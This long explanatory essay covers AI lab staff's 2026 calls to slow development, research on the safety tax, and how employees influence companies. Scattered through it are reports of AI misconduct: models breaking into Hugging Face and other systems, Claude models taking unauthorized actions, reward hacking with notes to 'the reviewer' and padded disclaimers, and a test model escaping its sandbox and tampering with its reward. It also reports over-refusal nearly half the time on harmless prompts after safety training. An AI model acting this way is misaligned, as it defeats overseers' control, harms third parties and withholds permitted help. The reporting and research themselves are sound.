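An open letter can correct such mistakes by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. The Center for AI Safety gave this as one purpose of its 2023 statement on extinction. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing the July 2026 letter. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs all see that the others want to slow down.

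Klingner is probably right to apply the idea to rival labs, because researchers know less about what people at other companies think. The idea fits Anthropic's own staff less well. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, one colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". These employees already knew that their colleagues were worried, so something else must have kept them from speaking publicly.

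### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The letter warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

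The open letter's signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, not for anyone to slow it now. The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* how its wording widened its appeal. The letter separates preparing to act from acting, refers to pacing rather than a pause, and doesn't spell out the threat to human existence, so people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was.

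Their comments differed widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

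By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed the letter, 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The count reached 1,324 by early August.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Notebookcheck reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it as companies only after it went live.

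### What share of staff signed

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July:

| Employer | Signatures | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn counts people who list a company as their employer, so it can include those who left without updating their profiles, and it misses anyone without a profile. Trask counted the signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. The Google figure is the least reliable. The signatories include people from outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, but the LinkedIn count of 10,219 is far too small to cover all of Google. Some signatories are therefore missing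 from that count, and 1.9% probably overstates DeepMind's share.

The shares also count all staff, including recruiters and salespeople, although researchers' opinions matter most here. Hypothetically, if 3,000 of Anthropic's employees did technical work and 500 of them signed, the share among technical staff would be about 17%.

The shares of staff who signed the letter, 10% at Anthropic and 3% at OpenAI, are best read as a rough minimum for how many wanted the option of pacing. Some of those who didn't sign surely disagreed with the letter. Others may not have seen it on the first day, or may have agreed with it but feared the consequences, distrusted the US government or wanted something much stronger. The percentages are weak evidence of how many staff wanted to slow down immediately, since several signatories did not.

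### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on 8 September after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in a post that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

*Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. He didn't accuse either company of faking its safety work. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

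Although Axios called him a whistleblower, Coxon revealed no secret and accused nobody of breaking the law, so Grassley's bill would probably have done little for him. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have begun to vest two months later. This makes his sincerity easier to believe, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

Current employees backed Coxon within about a day. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a post agreeing with him. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour. Marks said he was speaking for himself. His remark about seniority is one insider's impression, though he was well placed to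 form it.

Staff at other companies followed that week. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". On 10 September Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She suggested that people wondering whether to leave also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". *It's About Power* recommends something similar, since engineers who have little power over a company individually may have a good deal as a large group.

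### Did a dam break?

Leahy described these events as "a bit of a dam break", meaning that people were finally saying what they had long believed. His organisation campaigns for regulation, so he has an incentive to believe that many insiders privately agree with him, but the evidence mostly supports him about September. The messages in Anthropic's group chat fit his description almost exactly. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter, so they were already concerned before September. Coxon's argument wasn't new either, since more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

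However, some people did become more worried in 2026. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Coxon said such incidents had added to his concerns, though he described the change as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "eventually it kind of snapped".

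The break-in probably mattered less to the July letter than the timing suggests. The letter doesn't mention it, and only a few of the published comments do. Many more are about the speed of progress. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of his team's work every month, and Matthew Rahtz of Google called the recent pace a shock. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic had already published an essay in March on restraining AI development. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked three companies to 30 July, two days after the letter, so the disclosure can't explain the first 1,134 signatures. If staff changed their minds in 2026, watching AI take over their own work may have influenced them more than the break-in did.

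A more sceptical explanation is that signing had come to carry little risk. An engineer at Anthropic who signed the July letter was agreeing with the chief executive. The signatories asked the government to act and asked nothing of the companies, which endorsed the letter the same day. Anthropic, the company whose chief executive had signed, also had the largest share of signatories, though it has always attracted people who worry about AI, which would also explain this. By September some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

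Low risk can't be the whole explanation for why staff spoke out, because 267 signatories, or 24%, still withheld their names. Six of 13 did so in 2024, so speaking out may have become less frightening, but many people were still afraid. Staff had also signed letters that were awkward for their employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that earlier in 2026 nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, while both were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon. The July letter had only 521 signatories from those two companies on its first day, even with OpenAI's approval.

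The September statements are harder to dismiss because Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their employer couldn't yet do what it would need to do. They also took less of a risk than they would have at most companies. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei himself called for slower progress.

An anonymous survey from before July would help separate these explanations. If it showed that staff were already very worried, Leahy would be right that they had only been keeping quiet, and a later survey could show how much opinion had moved since. AIWI was running a similar survey in June 2026, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asked what concerns they had heard about and what stopped people speaking up. AIWI promised a report but doesn't appear to have published one. People with a grievance would probably be the most likely to answer, so the results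 might exaggerate how many were afraid, but they would still be the only figures from the months before so many people spoke out.

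## Does safety work slow progress?

The employees who asked for pacing in 2026 thought that safety might need more time than competition between companies allows. Many critics agree that safety work slows progress, and object to it for that reason. Slowing progress can mean several things. Safety training can make a model worse at its job. A safety team uses engineers and chips that could have been used to build a more capable model. And a company that stops to fix a problem may lose time to a rival. These effects are largely independent, and researchers have measured only the loss of performance at all well.

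Few practitioners regard safety work as a burden, at least when asked in general terms. In Field's survey, only 17% agreed that "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", and the average answer was 2.17 on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents from industry disagreed most, averaging 1.86, though there were fewer than 20 of them. However, the statement combines two claims, so a researcher who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth the delay has no good answer. The few safety researchers averaged 2.14, about the same as everyone else, and they presumably don't think their own work is a waste of time. The 17% is decent evidence that few researchers resent safety work, but not that few think it slows progress.

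### How the costs come apart

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that just ten minutes of safety training on eight chips cut a model's average score on reasoning tests by about half.

In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This took a lot of skilled labour, but it didn't make any existing model worse at reasoning.

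A company that stops a training run for a month while a few engineers repair its monitoring may lose little besides time. The finished model may be just as capable, and most of the staff and chips can do other work in the meantime. Evidence that safety training makes a model worse at mathematics is therefore a poor argument against a pause, and a training method that avoids this harm wouldn't reduce the delay a pause causes.

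### What safety training does to a model

Researchers call the loss of performance the alignment tax, or safety tax. The term sometimes also covers money and time, but most studies measure only test scores. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as a model's reasoning performance before safety training minus its performance afterwards, or zero if performance improved. A model that falls from 63% to 56% has a tax of 7 points.

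*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the safety tax, in 2021. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported that training on human feedback had lowered scores on some standard language tests, and that mixing in some of the original training text recovered much of the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, which found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tested, but it still left a small loss.

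Newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which gives safety training more to damage. Huang and colleagues started with a model that other researchers had already trained to reason. They gave it five rounds of training on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using one of two datasets. In one, each response was a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal. In the other, the response included a long chain of reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and science, and put 1,000 new harmful questions to it:

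| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe, but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The longer responses lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. The table also shows that learning to reason had made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%, an effect of capability training that critics of safety work rarely mention.

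Safety work can also make a model less capable without making it safer. With another model, LIMO32B, the longer responses lowered the score on a graduate-level science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training in this way. But their method was crude. The model was trained only on harmful questions for five rounds, and the short version also included hardly any thinking, so the model may simply have learned to think less.

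Sun and colleagues used a more careful method. They mixed harmful questions with ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Another AI model graded each response to a harmful question on whether it identified the danger, avoided harmful content, reached an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offered something useful instead.

They also changed how the training adjusts the model. At each step the algorithm computes one direction of change that would make the model safer, *g*ₛ, and another that would make it reason better, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, their inner product is negative, and the algorithm removes the conflicting part of the safety step:

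*g*ₛ′ = *g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

Suppose the reasoning direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is −0.6, which is negative, so the two directions conflict. The algorithm removes the part of the safety direction that opposes reasoning, which leaves a smaller step of (0, 0.8). If the directions don't conflict, it leaves the safety step unchanged. The correction protects reasoning only approximately, for small steps and for the kinds of problem in the training mix.

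The results were much better than Huang's. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. In a model twice that size, the general average rose slightly, from 73.35 to 73.84. Some individual scores still fell, including one of the smaller model's coding scores, which went from 39.8 to 33.7.

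They also leave out harmless questions that the model refuses to answer. Sun and colleagues tested this with prompts that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The model refused 4.67% of them before safety training and 47.67% afterwards. Extra training on harmless prompts brought this down to 22.33% but lowered scores on the safety tests by about three points. The 7-billion-parameter model that kept its general abilities appears to be the version that refused nearly half, since the safety scores match. These prompts are deliberately tricky, so an ordinary user would meet far fewer refusals. But Sun and colleagues go too far when they say their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, because the model now gives unhelpful answers in place of some of the wrong ones.

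The ordinary problems in the training mix explain only part of the improvement over Huang's results. When Sun and colleagues left them out, the smaller model scored about 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 3.6 lower in coding, far less than the 31 points that Huang's model lost. Rewarding a model for reasoning well about danger may do less damage than training it to copy short refusals, though the two teams used different models and tests.

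Anthropic has some evidence that models can fairly often be made safer with little loss of capability. It had Claude search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery, in small models. For each failure, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score without lowering the capabilities that Anthropic measured. But Anthropic had excluded any method that did lower them, so the experiment shows that such fixes exist but not how much capability a typical fix sacrifices. Anthropic also acknowledges that it checked only a limited set of capabilities, so the methods may have damaged others.

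The size of the tax therefore seems to depend heavily on how skilfully developers train a model. But all these studies are about getting models to behave well on existing tests. None measures how large the tax would be for making a superintelligence safe, because nobody knows how to do that.

### Safety that customers want

Safety training sometimes makes a product better. In the InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model contained less knowledge but was better at doing what people asked. If its training counts as safety work, then safety work made the product better overall.

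Reward hacking is a more recent example. Safety researchers see a warning sign when a programming assistant learns to pass its tests without solving the problem, and the habit also makes the assistant worse at programming. A company that trains it out of the model makes the model both safer and more useful.

The blogger thezvi thinks this is true of safety work in general, at least for now. In thezvi's view, frontier companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment, and moving resources into it would benefit them even if it slowed progress on raw capabilities a little, because more people would buy the result. This opinion isn't backed by figures, and it doesn't explain why companies competing this hard would pass up the sales. They might be too hurried to notice the opportunity, or the extra sales might not exist.

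Customers will mostly pay for safety they can see. Safety training makes the product worse for someone who wants help writing a computer virus, and the people it protects aren't the ones paying. Customers also gain little from knowing that a model behaved well during a test inside the company. So they will probably pay much more for work to reduce reward hacking in everyday tasks than for work on containment, which failed in the Hugging Face incident.

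### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety researchers worry about the opposite, that their work speeds up the technology they are trying to make safe. The usual example is training on human feedback, which helped make chatbots popular. Ren and colleagues give another example, scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people). They say researchers increasingly use the term for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, which makes it better at mathematics.

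Automated alignment research could be another case. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model and tested the result. Little in that process is specific to safety. If the tests measured programming instead of deception, this would be a form of the automated AI research that worries the people who signed the July letter.

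When Ren and colleagues compared safety tests with capability, they covered many more than the two tests of human preferences. Their capability score is the weighted combination of test results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. The correlations below show how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety test, where a higher result always means a safer model:

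| What the test is meant to check | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Overseeing stronger models, using long reading passages (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Fairness in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting tricks people have written to get round a model's rules | −31.4% |
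| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability, so better scores on them are no evidence of a tradeoff and not much evidence of safety work. More capable models did worse on the tests at the bottom of the table, which include flattery and dangerous knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that progress alone will make AI safe, because someone has to do extra work in these areas just to keep scores from falling.

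The correlations in *Safetywashing* compare different models, so they don't show that safety research advances capabilities, although people sometimes use them that way. More capable models tend to be more truthful, but a training method could still make a model more truthful without making it more capable. Similarly, taller schoolchildren read better because they are older, but reading lessons don't make children grow. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capabilities means only that a test measures something else, not that the test is good.

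Later research illustrates their point about labels. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had been popular in safety research for experiments in scalable oversight, and Ren and colleagues found that it correlated 77.7% with capability. Eight months later, Huang and colleagues used the same questions to measure how much reasoning ability models lose in safety training.

Huang's team and Sun's team both avoid the main problem by comparing the same model before and after training and reporting its general abilities alongside its safety. This is good practice, but it may not last, because Ren and colleagues found that researchers often dropped such precautions once a test became popular. Ren's team would prefer tests that a model can't pass just by being bigger, and they want the designers of new safety tests to publish how closely scores correlate with capability.

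### Staff and computing power

Safety's share of research is easiest to see in published papers. Silva and Oduro found that it rose from 0.5% of conference papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, by a narrow definition of safety. The number of papers not mainly about safety also rose, from 6,912 to 18,878, because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Other research might have grown faster without the competition, but safety took at most a small part of the growth.

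Papers are weak evidence about the frontier companies, which publish only some of their work. None of these companies appears to publish regular figures for the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power in 2023, but the pledge does not show how much it later used. The 150 engineers Anthropic temporarily moved would be about 2.7% of the 5,567 people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn in July. That figure is not the share of staff working on safety, because it leaves out the existing safety teams and some researchers who also left model training for a while to work on safeguards and security. Much of the effort also went into protecting the company from outside attackers.

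Even with better figures, it would be hard to decide what counts as safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, and spent about a month rebuilding the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments, some because they let the model cheat and others because they were broken or set up wrongly. Fixing a task that rewards cheating is safety work, but so in part is the ordinary engineering of fixing an impossible task, because Anthropic has found that impossible tasks also teach models to cheat. A critic and a spokesperson could therefore honestly give very different estimates of how much of that month went to safety.

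The computing power needed for safety training varies a great deal. Huang's method took minutes on eight chips but ruined the model. Sun and colleagues also used eight chips for most of their models, but they used 1,024 for the largest, which had 671 billion parameters. Developers may be able to avoid some of the performance loss by using more computing power. Automation could reduce the amount needed. Anthropic says the best method Claude found for Opus 4.8 needed just over 2,000 training examples and was about 15,000 times more efficient than the company's usual procedure.

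Moving resources away from safety wouldn't necessarily produce an equal gain in capabilities. A chip that runs a safety experiment could run a capability experiment instead, but researchers don't switch as easily. Neel Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if his work weren't reducing risk from AI, so closing his team would probably not give the company another capability researcher. Companies also have a greater shortage of chips than of willing applicants, so the computing power used for safety is a better measure than the number of staff of how much it slows capability work.

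### Days and weeks

Anthropic has published the clearest account of time lost to safety. In February 2026 it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from before it had learned these habits, changed the environments, and resumed training.

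The later interruptions were longer. After the July incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August.

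These figures are probably higher than the real delays. Anthropic paused only some environments, and other training could continue. The April freeze stopped changes to the environments, but training itself may have continued. Anthropic hasn't said how much later any model came out because of the pause or the freeze. The three days aren't an exact measure of the delay either, because repairing the environments also took time, but a model that kept its bad habits might have needed more work later.

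Neglecting safety can also cause delays. By spring Anthropic was making new training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the automatic warnings. The company suspects that flaws in this process contributed to the July incidents, which led to weeks of pauses. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward, while Anthropic's production models misbehaved much less. More checking earlier might have prevented some of the delay in August.

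That argument favours precautions that prevent expensive accidents in the near future, which most companies will eventually want anyway. It gives little reason to guard against a danger that may appear two models later. In that case, the decision depends on how close the nearest rival is.

### A race in which the same company wins anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

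Suppose two labs have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and both know this. If both choose full safety, their scores are −0.5 and −0.7. The stronger lab wins and the risk is zero.

Now suppose that each lab thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. The weaker lab can cut its safety to just under 0.8, which raises its score just above −0.5 and puts it ahead. The stronger lab has to cut its own safety to regain the lead, and the weaker one can cut again. The weaker lab can't go below zero safety, where its score is 0.3. The stronger lab can match that score with a safety level of 0.2. It still wins, as it would have if neither had cut safety, but the chance of disaster is now 80%.

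The size of the risk depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. If the leader's safety is *s*, the gap in capability is Δ and the enmity is *e*, the weaker lab can expect about *s* − Δ from undercutting the leader and *s*(1 − *e*) from letting it win. Undercutting pays only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can safely choose Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With the gap of 0.2:

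| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The 80% figure therefore assumes that the labs would as soon have a catastrophe as see a competitor succeed, which is extreme. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but nothing they have said in public suggests they feel that way. But a close race can be just as dangerous with much less hostility. If the gap were only 0.05, an enmity of 0.25 would be enough to lower the leader's safety to 0.2 again.

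How much safety slows a lab matters even more. In the example, a lab that gives up all its precautions gains a full point, twice the stronger lab's entire capability. If the labs had capabilities of 5 and 3 instead, the weaker lab couldn't close the gap of 2 by skipping precautions, and the leader would choose full safety even at maximum enmity. Safety methods that take less time and money therefore also reduce what a company can gain by skipping them. And where safety improves the product, as human feedback did, it is wrong to subtract it from a team's score.

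Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams at maximum enmity whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average risk of 50% if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and about 67% if both teams know both. With five teams the figures are 80% and 83%. AI companies know a lot about one another because they release their models and publish the scores. Secrecy is a poor remedy, though, because companies can't check an agreement without information. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

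The two labs in the example need an agreement. The stronger lab would win either way, so both could choose full safety without changing the result. But at maximum enmity the weaker lab would have a strong reason to cheat, so each would need a way to check on the other. Real companies also don't know for certain who is ahead, and one that expects to lose might refuse to sign.

Another generous assumption in the model is that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. But Hubinger says there is no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. For that problem, delay only gives researchers time to look for a method, and nobody can say how long it would take to find one.

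## Does staff opinion change what companies do?

Staff opinion sometimes changes what AI companies do. Employees have had the most success when many of them acted together and asked for something that required little of the company, or that investors or executives also wanted. They have rarely secured a lasting share of computing power for safety research or a long delay to a product. There are fewer than ten well-known cases, and in most of them other pressures also favored the same outcome.

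### Ways to influence a company, and what gets in the way

An employee who is worried about a product usually starts by arguing against it in a launch review or an email to an executive. Outsiders rarely hear about these arguments, whether they succeed or fail. Employees can also protest together, as they did in the July 2026 letter, or resign. A resignation deprives the company of a skilled worker and may embarrass it, but it ends that person's say in what the company does.

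People can also refuse to join. Amodei believes recruits have changed rival companies by telling them which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to choose it. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts recruits.

Some employees go further and found a rival, as Amodei and several colleagues did when they left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Worried researchers at OpenAI now have somewhere else to go, which makes their threats to leave more credible. But the founders also gave up their influence inside OpenAI and created another competitor.

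Money is the most obvious pressure against delaying products for safety. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was raising funds in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who pay that much expect products to sell. Employees who own shares also lose money if a delay lowers the company's value.

Rivals give executives a reason to overrule cautious staff. Fortune (2025) reported that a 2025 OpenAI rule lets the company match less careful competitors even with models that pose "critical risk", although it had previously said it wouldn't release anything above "medium risk". A reorganisation may also break up a team that was objecting, even if nobody intended that.

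### Google's drone contract and its ethics leads

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of it early the next year. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter in April 2018 asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, though not all military work.

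Staff got most of what they asked for, but agreeing to it cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first. Leaked emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year, which would have been less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company. Executives also worried about bad press, which is hard to separate from staff pressure because employees were the source of much of the coverage.

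The victory lasted until February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

The next dispute at Google was about research. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its ethical AI team together. In late November 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. In early December, Google said it was accepting her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. More than 2,600 employees signed a protest asking the company to explain its decision and commit to research integrity. In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell, who had been searching her work emails for evidence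 of how Google had treated Gebru. The company said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had made employees doubt their place at the company. Google also changed its procedures for reviewing papers and handling sensitive departures, put a new leader in charge of responsible AI, and promised to enlarge the team, but it did not reinstate either researcher.

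These concessions are hard to interpret. Google said the paper had fallen short of its standards and the rest was a personnel matter, which would mean the company had no decision to reverse. Critics pointed out that the paper was about large language models, which Google was already using in search. If they are right, staff were challenging something much closer to the company's main business than a drone contract.

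### OpenAI's staff save its chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

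The crisis over Sam Altman's removal is the clearest example of the power of AI staff. They used it against OpenAI's board, whose duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors, so many people see the crisis as a defeat for safety. However, Emmett Shear, whom the board briefly appointed as chief executive, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

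Employees had strong personal reasons to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they could threaten to leave without much risk. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back. The board might have given in to the investors alone, but it could hardly have run an AI company without researchers.

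### The Superalignment team

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years. That amount was fixed, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI added computing power. If the total grew tenfold, the team's entire allotment would be 2% of it.

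Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its members into other research groups.

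OpenAI's separate safety team most likely went short of chips because capability researchers and paying customers wanted the same chips. Two other points may help explain why the team was disbanded and why Sutskever left, but they don't explain the shortage. OpenAI said that spreading safety researchers across the company would help it reach its safety goals, and a separate team can be easy to ignore. Sutskever's part in the dismissal of Altman would probably have made it hard for him to stay in any case.

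OpenAI did give in to pressure that month over the exit terms that had threatened former employees' vested shares, but this concession didn't require any chips or delay any product.

### The resignations of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. In a public letter, Sharma wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, both personally and within the organisation, but didn't ask for any particular change. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week, when the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig feared that advertising would give OpenAI an incentive to exploit the private things people tell the chatbot. Hitzig proposed other ways to pay for free access, but OpenAI went ahead with the test.

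The same week, news came out that OpenAI had closed its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to help ensure that AGI benefits everyone. The team had only six or seven members. OpenAI moved them to other work, gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, and described the change as a routine reorganisation. No good evidence links the closure to the resignations.

These departures don't seem to have changed either company's plans. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that most people at the companies remained confident they could steer the technology without serious damage to society. A researcher who resigns when most colleagues are this confident may get a lot of publicity but has little bargaining power. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had far more visible effects, probably because many colleagues already agreed with him and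 said so.

### Getting safety work adopted from inside

Staff mostly influence companies in less dramatic ways than resigning. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into products. The paper calls these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for new practices that their companies endorsed in public but seldom required. They had to persuade one product team after another, and relied heavily on personal relationships to do it.

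Ali and colleagues found three main obstacles to ethics work in companies. Companies organised their work around launches, so a team that raised a problem late looked like the cause of a delay. They rewarded managers for improving metrics, but ethical harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also separated ethics workers from the people they had spent months persuading.

Because the company didn't require ethics work, the person who raised a problem bore the risk. A product manager could treat an objection as one employee being difficult. Ali and colleagues found that the risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Their study covers ordinary technology companies, but the obstacles are probably similar for safety staff at frontier companies, who also have to delay launches based on evidence that is hard to quantify.

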